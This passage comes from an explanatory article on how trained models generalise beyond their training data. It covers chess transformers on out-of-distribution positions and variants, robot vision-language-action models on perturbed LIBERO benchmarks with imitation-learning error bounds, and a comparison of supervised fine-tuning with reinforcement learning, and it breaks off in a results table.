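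Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a network with 270 million weights on DeepMind's positions. They trained it to predict Stockfish's best moves, without giving it evaluations of the alternatives, and no outside program prevented it from making illegal moves. Before training, they removed the roughly 0.4% of positions in which a player had either more pieces of one type than at the start, such as three white queens, or two bishops on squares of the same colour. Such positions arise only after a pawn has reached the far side of the board and become another piece.

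| Test positions | Legal moves | Same move as Stockfish |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles of the removed types | 99.6% | 67.7% |
| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Artificial boards with up to 15 knights and four rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |

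The network made four illegal moves in the 1,000 puzzles of the removed types. In each case it moved a pinned piece, one that has to stay where it is to protect the king. A piece was pinned in 342 of the puzzles, so the network usually followed this rule too.

The last column is harder to interpret. A puzzle normally has one good move, while a starting position has several, so a network can choose a different first move from Stockfish and still play well. In Chess960, the network opened with d4 or c4, both standard opening pawn moves in ordinary chess, in 695 of the 959 starting positions. Stockfish chose those moves in only 267. The network seems to have carried over its usual openings, largely regardless of how the pieces behind the pawns were arranged.

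### A game with a different goal

Mészáros and colleagues also tested their network in full games. They ran tournaments between it and five weakened versions of Stockfish, at levels 0 to 4 out of 20, and separately let it play people and bots on Lichess.

| Game | Legal moves in the tournament | Share of tournament points | Place out of six | Lichess rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary chess | 99.92% | 61% | 3rd | 1550 |
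| Chess960 | 99.36% | 36% | 5th | 1571 |
| Horde | 95.96% | 15% | 6th | 1178 |

In Horde, White has 36 pawns and no king. White still tries to checkmate Black, but Black wins by capturing every white piece. The opponents in this tournament were versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program that supports such variants. The network's training data included no boards without a white king, and its input format could not encode the new goal.

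The network won 76 of its 500 Horde games. The table of results implies that it won 31 as White and 45 as Black, but the text gives 76 as the number for Black alone. It may have done better as Black because Black's goal in Horde is to capture all of White's pieces, and capturing pieces is also useful in ordinary chess. Black also has a slight advantage in Horde.

A network that rarely makes illegal moves can still be likely to make one over a whole game. If illegal moves occurred independently at the rates in the table, the network would have a 97% chance of making 40 legal moves in a row in ordinary chess, 77% in Chess960 and 19% in Horde.

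A description of the new rules would probably help, but might not be enough. *Probing Policy-Level Memorization in Reasoning LLMs via Atomic Chess* tested the language models Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, both since superseded, on a variant in which captures also destroy neighbouring pieces. The prompt explained this rule, and the test used positions where habits from ordinary chess conflict with it. The models' moves reduced their winning chances by 2.1 to 4.6 times as much as in the same positions under standard rules. Performance collapsed without the explanation, so the models did use it, but they sometimes correctly worked out why a move was bad and then played it anyway.

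### Why the Chess960 results seem to differ

DeepMind's network was rated 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in Chess960, a loss of 515 points. The later network gained 21 points, from 1550 in ordinary chess (1493 in blitz) to 1571 in Chess960. The two were almost equal at Chess960, so DeepMind's network lost more mostly because it was much stronger at ordinary chess.

The later network was weaker at ordinary chess despite having 30 times as many weights, possibly in part because of its training. It learned only from best moves, which contain less information than evaluations. In DeepMind's experiments with equal numbers of examples, networks trained on best moves were about 250 points weaker than those trained on evaluations. The later network also processed a sixteenth as many examples during training, because it took the same number of steps with smaller batches. It had no safeguard against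 repetition, which Mészáros and colleagues blame for many of its draws. It drew 41% of its Lichess games in bullet, the fast form of ordinary chess in which it was rated 1550.

The later network also faced different opponents in the two formats, with humans playing 14% of its bullet games but 57% of its Chess960 games. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that Chess960 also weakens human players, who rely on familiar patterns and openings, while Stockfish searches the same way in both. The network's Chess960 opponents had an average rating of 2041, and it scored 30% against them. A player rated 1571 would be expected to score about 6% if every opponent were rated 2041, so either the opponents varied widely in strength or the network's rating, based on 100 games, was unreliable.

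The tournaments are a better comparison because the opponents were the same five versions of Stockfish. The network's share of the points fell from 61% in ordinary chess to 36% in Chess960. Poor opening moves by the network cannot explain the drop, because Stockfish had played the first ten moves for both sides in every Chess960 game. Both studies therefore found a substantial loss of skill in Chess960. DeepMind's result does not show whether its network followed the rules there, because outside software supplied the legal moves. The 2026 conference version of the later study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, puts more emphasis on the difference between following the rules and playing well. It describes the network's grasp of the rules as robust and its strategic reasoning as more limited.

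### Rules, tactics and strategy

A network can learn the rules, tactics or strategy of chess without learning the other two. The rules determine which moves are legal. Tactics are short sequences of moves, such as a threat that wins a piece. Strategy concerns longer plans, such as how to arrange the pawns or protect the king.

The rules transfer best, probably because they depend on only part of the board. A knight moves the same way whether its side has two knights or ten, and ordinary games contain examples of knights on every square. The main complication is the king's safety, which was involved in all the illegal moves in the puzzles. A good plan depends on how all the pieces work together, and ordinary games cover only some of their possible arrangements.

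The evidence on tactics is mixed. Mészáros and colleagues' network fully solved 58.8% of ordinary puzzles and 54.7% of puzzles with types of position that had been removed from its training data. The drop is small, but the unfamiliar puzzles came from real games and may have differed from ordinary ones only in an extra queen or a misplaced bishop. Networks can also fail at tactics in positions like those they were trained on. *CHSM8* (2026), which describes a chess network that accepts written requests for a playing style, notes that networks without search still make tactical errors that an engine would avoid.

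DeepMind's largest network was good at strategy in ordinary chess, and the strong players who reviewed its games praised several long-term sacrifices. A smaller version did poorly in Chess960, where its strategy, its tactics or both may have been weaker. Its rating can't distinguish between these explanations because it combines the two skills.

Puzzle scores are also a narrow measure of chess ability. For *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained a network with 25 million weights only on positions and their best moves. The network beat chess language models with 3 billion and 4 billion weights on sets of puzzles. Tang argues that pattern-matching largely explains the high scores reported for chess language models, which some researchers had taken as evidence that the models understand chess.

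### Training data that researchers can inspect

Because DeepMind released its dataset, Mészáros and colleagues could remove every position with three white queens. A short program can count the queens, so they could be certain that none of these positions remained, whereas the researchers who removed drawings from CLIP's training data had to use classifiers that made mistakes. Another program can check whether a move is legal, and Stockfish can evaluate positions that no person has ever played.

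Researchers have much less control when they test general language models. Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026), in *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, could not inspect the models' training data, so they used a database of master games to estimate how familiar each position was. The familiar positions each occurred at least 1,000 times in the database. They made less familiar positions by playing random moves from the start of a game, and the least familiar by placing pieces at random.

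| Model, at its lowest reasoning setting | Illegal moves, familiar positions | Illegal moves, after random moves | Illegal moves, randomly placed pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |

Some of Claude's failures in the last column were answers that exceeded the length limit, but the figure is still 54.3% without them. More reasoning reduced illegal moves in GPT-5, the only model the researchers tested at two settings. The rules are the same in all three groups, so the increase is good evidence that these models did not apply them reliably. It is weaker evidence about the effect of unfamiliarity alone, because the groups also differ in material and tactical complexity. Pleiss and colleagues acknowledge that they could not vary familiarity separately or rule out that the models had seen some of the test positions.

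Even when the training data is known, a position outside it is new only in some respects. The training data for Mészáros and colleagues' network contained no positions with three white queens, but it contained millions with one, and all queens move the same way.

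## Robots trained on demonstrations and given written instructions

A robot arm's actions determine what its cameras show next, so a small mistake can take the arm into a situation that nobody recorded. Chess networks trained on engine evaluations also face positions their own moves helped create, but an engine can label any position in a fraction of a second. Robot training usually needs a human operator to supply the labels, and operators mostly record tasks that go well. Robots trained on these recordings now complete nearly every task in a standard simulated test. But many of the same models failed when two new benchmarks in 2025 changed the test's scenes and instructions, and some performed the task from training regardless of the instruction.

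### From images and words to motions

Most of these robots run on vision-language-action models. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large VLM-based Vision-Language-Action Models for Robotic Manipulation*, define them as systems that use a large vision-language model, pretrained on web images and text, to interpret a scene and an instruction and to help generate a robot's actions. The input x is one or more camera images, a written instruction and often the robot's joint readings. The label y is the motion the operator made at that moment. Supervised learning of actions from recorded demonstrations is called behaviour cloning.

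An action is a short list of numbers, typically seven, for the movement and rotation of the robot's hand and the state of its gripper. Google's RT-2 represented these numbers as text tokens so that a language model could output them like words. OpenVLA, an openly available model with 7 billion weights, was trained on about 970,000 demonstrations on real robots. It divides the range of each number into 256 bins and predicts a bin for each. Later models such as OpenVLA-OFT and π0 output continuous values. In π0, a smaller second network starts from random numbers and refines them into a motion over several steps.

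Many models predict a chunk of consecutive actions at once. *Leap-VLA* (Yang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that predicts 20 actions at intervals of 50 milliseconds, or one second of motion. The robot normally carries out the first ten before the model predicts a new chunk from fresh images. Because the model's weights are fixed, the robot can correct a mistake only if the model's next input shows the mistake and the model has learned to correct it.

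### How small mistakes compound

Suppose a robot must carry a cup along a demonstrated path in T steps. While the arm is on the path, the model chooses a wrong action with probability ε at each step. Once the arm leaves the path, no demonstration covers its situation, and in the worst case every later action is wrong. An ordinary held-out test would measure an error rate of ε, because all its examples come from the demonstrated path.

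The probability that the first mistake happens at step t is at most ε. That mistake spoils step t and the T − t steps after it. Adding up all the possibilities gives

expected wrong steps ≤ ε × [T + (T − 1) + … + 1] = εT(T + 1)/2

which is of order εT². If the robot instead returned to the path straight after every mistake, the expected number would be only εT. The table compares the two cases for ε = 0.001.

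| Steps in the task | Wrong steps, immediate recovery | Wrong steps, no recovery |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| 200 | 0.2 | 18.8 |
| 400 | 0.4 | 70.5 |

If a robot can't recover from a mistake, doubling the task's length from 100 to 200 steps almost quadruples the number of wrong steps. *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) cites a 2010 proof by Ross and Bagnell that this worst case can occur in a problem with only three possible situations.

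### Asking the expert for corrections

DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), which Ross and co-workers introduced in 2011, collects labels for the situations that the learner itself reaches:

1. Train a model on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the model control the robot, and record the situations it reaches.
3. Ask the expert for the right action in each of those situations.
4. Add the new examples to the training set, retrain the model and repeat.

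How much this helps depends on how easily the expert could recover from a mistake. Let μ be the most wrong steps that a single wrong action can add to the total if the expert takes over straight afterwards. The total is then of order μεT. If the expert can always repair a mistake within three steps, the 400-step task in the table has about 1.2 wrong steps instead of 70.5, provided the model's error rate is still 0.001 in the situations its own actions lead to. If one mistake can ruin the whole task, for instance because the robot drops the cup, μ can be as large as T, and the total can again grow with the square of T.

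Rajaraman and co-workers proved in 2020 and 2021 that corrections from an expert can reduce a learner's loss. According to Foster and colleagues, the proofs concern learners that store a separate table of actions for each time step. When such a learner has only recordings, its loss must grow with T² in the worst case, but if it can query the expert, it can keep its loss to μT. An expert's time is expensive, and in many applications nobody can answer such queries, so most developers still train on recordings alone.

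### When the length of the task stops mattering

A neural network is unlike those tables because it uses the same weights at every step. For models of this kind, Foster and colleagues proved a much better bound for behaviour cloning:

lost reward ≤ 8R × log(2N/δ) / n

Here R is the largest total reward for a task, N is the number of different rules the learner can represent, n is the number of demonstrations, and δ is the probability that the bound fails. The number of steps in the task, T, does not appear in the bound. If the reward is 1 for finishing the task and 0 otherwise, R is 1, and a longer task needs no more demonstrations than a shorter one. If every step earns up to one point, R equals T, and the loss grows in proportion to T, not T².

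The proof considers the chance that the model departs from the expert at any point. Until the first departure, the model and the expert are in the same situations, so an error rate measured on the expert's path also applies to the model's. After that, the model can lose at most R. The εT² calculation assumes a fixed error rate per step, so the chance of a departure rises with every extra step. Foster and colleagues showed that when one set of weights serves all steps, and training uses the same logarithmic loss as language models, the number of demonstrations limits the chance of a departure over the whole task. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the model's shortfall relative to the expert did not increase with the length of the task.

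The theorem assumes that the learner can represent the expert's rule exactly and that the expert always acts the same way in the same situation. Under these assumptions, no method of querying the expert can improve on the bound for every class of rules. If the expert's actions vary, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with T².

Continuous actions cause a different problem, because a model can match an expert's word or chess move exactly but will almost never match a joint movement exactly. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that errors can then grow exponentially with T, even when the expert's rule is smooth and the physical system is stable, meaning that small disturbances die away on their own.

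Their proof uses two systems, each with its own expert, and the learner cannot tell from the demonstrations which system it is controlling. Each expert keeps its own system stable but would destabilise the other. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but would not copy either expert. Any smooth, deterministic rule that copies the demonstrations well destabilises one of the systems, and small deviations then grow. If the model's reactions enlarge a deviation by 10% at each step, an error of 1 mm grows to 117 mm in 50 steps. In a simulation of such a system, controllers that did nothing or acted at random were eventually closer to the expert's path than any of the trained models.

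Two common features of robot models, action chunks and diffusion policies, reduce the problem. While the robot carries out a chunk of actions, it does not react to its own deviation, which gives a stable system time to settle. Diffusion policies, which generate actions by refining random noise, did better than ordinary behaviour cloning, and better still when combined with chunks. If the system itself is unstable, no method that learns only from recordings can always avoid exponential growth in error. However, even simple behaviour cloning avoids it if the demonstrations spread out enough around the expert's usual path and the expert's actions keep the system stable. Covering the area close to the path can therefore matter more than the number of demonstrations that follow it perfectly.

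### LIBERO-Plus and LIBERO-PRO

LIBERO is a standard set of 40 simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves bowls, soup cans and other household objects. By 2025 the best models completed more than 95% of them. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on versions of these tasks that each changed one of seven things: the camera position, the arm's starting pose, the object layout, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the wording of the instruction. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each of four models completed.

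| Model | Standard | Camera | Starting pose | Layout | Lighting | Wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 1.1% | 4.1% | 31.6% | 4.4% | 26.8% |
| π0 | 94.2% | 15.8% | 6.6% | 70.4% | 79.6% | 61.0% |
| UniVLA | 95.2% | 4.3% | 50.3% | 34.3% | 59.1% | 71.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1% | 59.7% | 37.2% | 77.1% | 85.8% | 81.5% |

Only some of the changes were modest, though Fei and colleagues describe them all that way. The camera turned by as little as 2 degrees in some tests, but in others it moved to twice its original distance or a long way around the scene. Changing the arm's starting pose tests the theory above more cleanly, because it puts the arm where an early mistake might have taken it. This change reduced π0's success rate from 94.2% to 6.6%.

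The layout results suggest that several models had learned where the target usually stood. Extra objects on the table made little difference to them, but moving the target lowered their success sharply. A camera on the robot's wrist helped when the main camera was changed. OpenVLA-OFT completed 59.7% of tasks with the wrist camera and 16.8% without it. RIPT-VLA, which continues OpenVLA-OFT's training with reinforcement learning, was about as fragile, completing 58.3% of tasks after a change to the main camera and 36.7% after a change to the robot's starting pose.

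Combining two changes consistently lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate more than their separate effects would predict if they acted independently. For example, two independent changes that each halve the success rate would together reduce it to a quarter of its original value.

LIBERO-PRO, also from 2025, alters the same tasks in five ways. It can change the objects, swap their positions, reword the instruction, set a different task in the same scene or change the surroundings. Yang and colleagues report its official results for earlier models alongside their own.

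| Model | Objects | Positions | Wording | Task | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 90.5% | 0.0% | 90.5% | 0.0% | 38.8% |
| π0.5 | 96.0% | 20.8% | 95.8% | 0.8% | 52.8% |
| Leap-VLA | 90.0% | 9.5% | 85.7% | 20.4% | 45.1% |

π0.5, a successor to π0, completed 95.8% of tasks when the instruction used new words for the trained task and 0.8% when it set a new task.

### Why tolerance of rewording can be a bad sign

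A robot that ignores its instructions will do equally well however they are worded. A high score on reworded instructions could therefore mean either that the robot understands many phrasings or that it ignores them.

Fei and colleagues separated these explanations with two further tests. They first gave the models an empty instruction. In one of LIBERO's four task groups, every task involves picking up a named object, and OpenVLA-OFT succeeded at these tasks about as often as before. Its success rate fell substantially only in the group of longer tasks.

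The goal-replacement test kept the scene the same but changed the object named in the instruction, for example from "pick up the alphabet soup" to "pick up the tomato sauce". Success dropped almost to zero. In nearly all the runs examined, the robot carried out the task it had trained on in that scene, such as picking up the soup when the instruction named butter.

The training data explain how this can happen. If every demonstration in a given scene reaches for the soup, the scene alone predicts the action, and the instruction is redundant. Liu, Sima and colleagues (2026), in *Perturbot*, express this with conditional mutual information, which here measures how much the instruction reveals about the target once the scene is known:

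I(target; instruction given scene)

With only soup demonstrations, this is 0 bits, and adding more of them doesn't change it. The scene is a shortcut, as the background was for cows and camels. If half of the demonstrations in the same scene reach for the soup and half for the tomato sauce, each with a matching instruction, it is 1 bit, and a model that ignores the instructions will choose the wrong object half of the time.

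A robot can also follow only part of an instruction. In *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues (2026) trained models to control a real robot arm on pairs of tasks, such as rotating a carrot and moving a banana backwards by 5 cm, with 16 demonstrations of each. They then swapped the objects between tasks and asked the robot to rotate the banana. With the model π0.5, the robot usually went to the banana but moved it backwards instead of rotating it.

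Its score on the swapped tasks was 38.2%, compared with 95.8% on the trained ones. Even 38.2% overstates how well it did, because the scoring gave one point each for choosing the right object, making the right motion and completing the task. A robot that always chose the right object but then made the wrong motion would score 33.3%. The instruction controlled which object the robot used but had little influence on what the robot did with it.

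### Broader training and changed demonstrations

Newer models handle changes in a scene's appearance much better. Tsagkas and colleagues quote a LIBERO-Plus total of 84.6% for π0.5, while Fei and colleagues reported 53.6% for π0. π0.5 completed 72.0% of tasks after a camera change and 76.6% from a new starting pose, while π0 almost always failed in both conditions. The scores come from different papers, but small differences in testing would not explain such a large improvement. Tsagkas and colleagues attribute it to the variety of viewpoints and robots in π0.5's pretraining data. That variety did not teach the model to carry out a different task in a familiar scene, where it scored 0.8% on LIBERO-PRO.

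Fei and colleagues added the missing conditions to the training data by replaying recorded actions in simulations with new cameras, lighting, backgrounds, image noise and extra objects. They kept more than 20,000 successful runs and also reworded the instructions. Further training on this data raised OpenVLA-OFT's LIBERO-Plus total from 67.9% to 79.5%, and its score under camera changes from 55.6% to 92.8%. The training cameras were only 5 degrees from the test cameras, so the gain under camera changes mostly reflects better coverage of the test conditions. The new data included no changed starting poses, and the score under those changes rose only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

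Training can also prepare a model for delays. To save computing time, Yang and colleagues ran the slow vision-language part of a model only once every two seconds, while the part that controls the arm kept using its most recent output. The success rate on one group of LIBERO tasks fell from 97.5% to 61.4%. Training on examples with similar delays raised it to 91.8%, without any other change to the model.

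Perturbot, from October 2026, changes the demonstrations so that shortcuts no longer work. Liu and colleagues edited the wrist-camera images to add distracting objects away from the gripper's path, so the recorded action was still correct. They also wrote more precise instructions and added segments of failed and random motion, each labeled with what the robot was actually doing, such as moving an empty gripper to the left.

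Researchers tested π0.5 on a real robot that had to put a named object in a named container, using 50 new layouts. In separate trials, they checked whether a distracting object diverted the robot and whether the robot lifted its gripper after closing it on nothing.

| Training data | Success | Diverted by a distractor | Lifted after an empty grasp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 ordinary demonstrations | 42% | 68% | 82% |
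| 1,000 ordinary demonstrations | 48% | 66% | 80% |
| 500 demonstrations with Perturbot | 84% | 20% | 24% |
| 1,000 demonstrations with Perturbot | 96% | 14% | 18% |

With 50 layouts, a success rate near 50% is uncertain by about 14 points either way, so the gain from doubling the ordinary demonstrations could be due to chance. The gain from Perturbot is far larger. With 125 demonstrations, it reached a 48% success rate, the same as ordinary training on 1,000.

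Removing the wrist camera made the robot even less likely to be diverted (12%), but overall success fell to 26%. To avoid rewarding this kind of robustness, Liu and colleagues devised a score that combines two quantities. R measures how much the model's action changes when it should stay the same, for instance after a harmless rewording. S measures how much of a required change the model makes, for instance when the instruction names another object. The score is

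2S(1 − R) / (S + 1 − R)

A model that ignores its instruction has a perfect R of 0, but its S is also 0, so it scores 0. Across 36 trained models, this score had a rank correlation of 0.72 with how well they avoided shortcut failures on the robot, compared with 0.31 for ordinary task success.

Perturbot cannot turn a failed attempt into an example of recovery by relabelling it, so the robot can learn to reopen its gripper after an empty grasp only if someone has recorded that behaviour. On 50 simulated two-armed tasks, π0.5 trained only on tidy scenes completed 46.0% of tasks in randomised scenes. Perturbot raised this to 58.2%, still well below the 73.4% it reached in tidy scenes.

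### Separating the object from the motion

Tsagkas and colleagues instead changed the network. Their model, w²VLA, receives the names of the object and the skill separately. A vision-language model with frozen weights locates the named object in the image. The action generator receives this location first and then the skill, so it has less opportunity to link a particular object with a particular motion. They also hid the detailed image features half of the time during training.

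w²VLA scored 91.7% on the swapped tasks. On one of the four pairs of tasks, its score fell from 94.4% to 58.3% without the hiding, and to 55.6% when the skill came before the location in the input. The model could also apply its skills to objects not in the demonstrations, but it was less successful when an object's shape called for a different movement. For example, a mug needs a different grasp from a bottle.

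The new design is sensitive to camera position, a weakness that π0.5 largely avoids. On LIBERO-Plus, w²VLA's success rate fell from 88.6% to 9.8% when the camera moved, because it had learned to translate positions in the image into arm movements for one camera placement. In this test, the simulator gave it the objects' true outlines, which a real robot would not have. Rewording the instructions did not lower its score, because a separate planner converted them into the same short commands as before.

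### Training a robot to stop

A robot trained to imitate demonstrations normally has no way to decline a task, because every label in its training data is an action from a successful demonstration. When Yang and colleagues asked robots to handle objects that were missing from the scene, the robots kept moving and grasped unrelated objects or knocked things over. Similarly, the speech recognition model Whisper can write sentences for recordings without speech.

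The researchers added 240 examples in which the instruction named a missing object and the correct action was to stay still. Afterwards, the robot moved in about 41% of video frames when the named object was missing. Adding ordinary examples from the same scenes raised this to 66–70%. The robot stayed completely still in these cases only when the researchers also trained the model to describe the scene and judge whether it matched the instruction. It still completed all 20 test runs in which the task was possible.

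An early version of a separate safety check blocked every task, possible or not. All its training examples of impossible instructions came from one group of scenes, and it had learned to recognise those scenes. Adding possible instructions from the same scenes fixed the problem.

In *Learning When to Stop* (May 2026), Goel, Pei and Wang proposed a more general approach, which they call selective imitation. The learner gets labelled demonstrations from the training conditions. It also gets recordings of the same expert in the new conditions, but without the expert's actions, much as dashcam footage shows the road but not the driver's steering commands.

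Their method starts with all the rules that fit every labelled demonstration. It chooses one to control the robot and a small set of others to check it. The robot stops as soon as any of the checking rules would produce a different action. In the cow and camel example, the shape and background rules would give different labels to a cow standing on sand.

The expert's rule is one of the candidates, but which one is unknown. The method therefore uses the unlabelled recordings to choose a committee that rarely stops the robot later than any given candidate would. Whichever candidate is the expert's rule, the committee will usually stop the robot before it departs from what the expert would do. The size of the committee does not depend on the length of the task.

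The guarantee limits how often the robot stops in the training conditions, and how much worse than the expert it does in the new conditions before stopping, as a share of the largest possible cost. For an expert who always acts the same way in the same situation, with n recordings of each kind, both quantities are at most

6 × √(6k log N / n)

with probability at least 1 − δ, where N is the number of candidate rules and k is log₂(5/δ), rounded up. The bound is demanding. A network with only 1,000 weights of eight bits each can represent up to 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ rules. To bring both quantities below 10% with 95% confidence, the formula requires more than 800 million recordings of each kind. Such bounds are often pessimistic, but this one offers no practical assurance for models with billions of weights.

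It also rests on several assumptions:

- Recordings of the expert in the new conditions must exist before the robot works there.
- The effects of actions may change, but the right action in a given situation must stay the same.
- The expert's rule must be among those that the learner can represent. Goel and colleagues have a version without this assumption, but its guarantee weakens as the mismatch grows.

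The robot could stop in almost every attempt under the new conditions and still satisfy the guarantee, unless those conditions are close to the old ones. If a human takes over when the robot stops, the theory also assumes that the handover is possible at any moment and carries no penalty.

Goel and colleagues tested an approximate version in simulations and Atari games, with an expert taking over after each stop. When they made a pendulum 40% heavier, the method closed 99.8% of the gap between the cloned model and the expert, and it stopped in only 2.4% of attempts under the original conditions. When they cut the motor strength of a simulated walker to 40%, the method closed 51% of the gap. In four of the five environments, simpler rules based on disagreement between several models worked about as well.

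The committee must contain models that can disagree. For the walker, committee members trained only to copy the demonstrations closed 16% of the gap, while those also trained to differ from the main model on the new recordings closed 51%. In an easy version of one Atari game, the expert had taken the same action in every training situation, so the committee members always agreed and never stopped. The method also failed to help after a single shove at the start of a walk, because the situations that followed looked much like those in the training data.

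## Language models trained on worked solutions, compared with reinforcement learning

Robots trained on demonstrations often carried out a familiar task when the instruction named a different one. Language models can fail in a similar way after training on worked solutions to a narrow set of problems. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) found that supervised fine-tuning (SFT) caused this failure and reinforcement learning (RL) avoided it, and the title became a slogan. Later experiments have traced much of the difference to the training data.

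### How a language model learns to follow instructions

A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge collection of documents. At this stage it may have absorbed a lot of information and still be a poor assistant. Given the question "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because lists of questions are common on the web.

Supervised fine-tuning continues a model's training on chosen prompts and responses, applying the same next-word loss to the responses. It is called instruction tuning when the examples cover many kinds of request. Chu and colleagues cite two earlier projects on the effects of fine-tuning. FLAN fine-tuned a model on many tasks phrased as instructions, and the model then did much better on tasks outside that collection. LIMA found that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model the format of a good response and draws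 on abilities the model already has.

The instructions have to vary between examples, because otherwise a language model, like the robots, can ignore them and still reach a low loss.

### Learning from a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own responses, and a program or another model scores them. If r(x, y) is the reward for response y to prompt x, training looks for weights θ that maximise

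J(θ) = the average of r(x, y), with y sampled from the model's own responses to x

A common method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples several responses to each prompt and compares their rewards:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes responses with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely. Suppose a model solves a problem in two of eight attempts, earning 1 for each correct answer and 0 for each wrong one. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is 1.73 for each correct attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one.

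When reinforcement learning rewards only correctness, every correct solution earns the same reward, while the supervised loss favours the exact words of the recorded solution. Reinforcement learning also trains on text that the model already tends to write, which may be why several studies have found that it changes a model less than supervised training does. But it depends on some attempts succeeding. If every attempt at a problem fails, they all earn the same reward, and the model learns nothing from that problem.

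### A card game and a walk through the city

Chu and colleagues first used supervised learning to fine-tune Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, an openly available model that accepts text and images. They then trained one copy on more supervised examples and another with reinforcement learning, using the same amount of computation for each.

In their card game, GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's value once and equals 24. The training prompts stated that jacks, queens and kings all count as 10. The test prompts stated that they count as 11, 12 and 13, and every test hand contained at least one of them. Take an ace (which counts as 1), a three, a six and a king:

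| Rule in the prompt | Value of the king | A correct formula |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 10 | 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24 |
| Test | 13 | (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24 |

With a king worth 13, the first formula would give 33. A model that still treats the king as 10 will write a formula that equals 24 but uses a number that is not in the hand. In reinforcement learning, a correct formula earned 5 points, one with the right numbers but the wrong total lost 1, and one with numbers from outside the hand lost 2. The model had up to five tries at each hand and received feedback from a checking program when a try failed.

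The other task, V-IRL, uses street views of real cities. The model follows written directions and chooses a turn or a step forward at each point. It learned to answer with compass directions, such as "northeast", but the test required relative ones, such as "slightly left". Both tasks had a text version and an image version. In the image versions, the researchers separately tested how the model handled changes in appearance, training it on black cards and testing it on red ones, or training it on routes in New York and testing it on 18 routes in nine cities.

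| Change at test time | Before further training | After more supervised training | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Relative directions, text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Relative directions, images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Other cities | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

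Reinforcement learning raised every score, while supervised training lowered them all. The gap was largest in the text version of the navigation task, mostly because supervised training destroyed an ability the model already had. Beforehand, the model chose relative directions correctly in 80.8% of steps. Reinforcement learning raised this by 11 percentage points, while further supervised training lowered it by almost 80.

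The percentages measure different things. For the cards, they are the share of hands solved within the allowed tries, so even the better method solved only about one in seven under the new values. For relative directions, they are the share of individual steps the model got right. A model that gets 91.8% of steps right would complete about 43% of ten-step routes if its errors were independent, and one that gets 45.0% right would complete almost none. The figures for other cities match 3, 2 and 14 of the 18 routes, so the supervised model's decline there is one route.

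Supervised training also did poorly on the image version of the card game under the original rule. Chu and colleagues tried ten more training settings, and none showed steady improvement beyond a 30% success rate. They suspect that the many words of reasoning in each example dominated the loss, so the model learned too little from the few words that identify the cards. The image results for the new card values therefore compare a reinforcement learning model that had learned the game with a supervised model that had not learned it well.

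### Why reinforcement learning needed supervised training first

When Chu and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the original Llama model without supervised fine-tuning, every run failed. The model wrote long, rambling responses. In one example it began a Python program to try every combination of cards and never gave a formula, so the checking program had nothing to reward. Other models may not need supervised fine-tuning first, since the developers of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 reported success without it.

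Too much supervised training was also a problem. The researchers started one reinforcement learning run from a model that had overfitted so badly that it got less than 1% of steps right with relative directions. The run did not restore the lost ability. The training prompts still required compass directions, so relearning relative directions would not have increased the reward.

With equal computation, reinforcement learning raised the score under the new card values by 0.5 points when the model had one try at each hand and by 6.0 points when it had ten.

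Chu and colleagues also checked whether their supervised examples were too uniform. They trained a model on examples that included mistakes and the checking program's messages, but its score under the new card values still fell. They concluded that supervised training itself, not the data, caused the memorisation. The later papers mainly dispute this conclusion.

### October 2025: varied prompts and worked reasoning

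*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (Lin, Sang and colleagues, 2025) reproduced the collapse in two other models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, using the card game and Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. Early in supervised training, the models mostly followed a changed instruction, but this ability soon faded.

The researchers suspected that the models had learned to ignore the instruction because it was identical in every training example. To test this, they gave the models new names for the Sokoban moves, such as 1 for "up", but counted only the old names as correct. The models scored 93% and 90%, close to their results on ordinary puzzles, so they could still solve the puzzles but kept answering with the names used in training. The instruction had been redundant during training, as it was for robots that saw only one task in each scene.

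Lin and colleagues then varied the instructions in the training data, using random words for the moves and different values for the face cards, none above 10. They also replaced bare answers with solutions that showed the reasoning. The table shows the Llama model's success rate in the card game.

| Training | Original rule | Face cards all count as 5 | Face cards count as 11, 12, 13 | Five cards instead of four |
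|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 71% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
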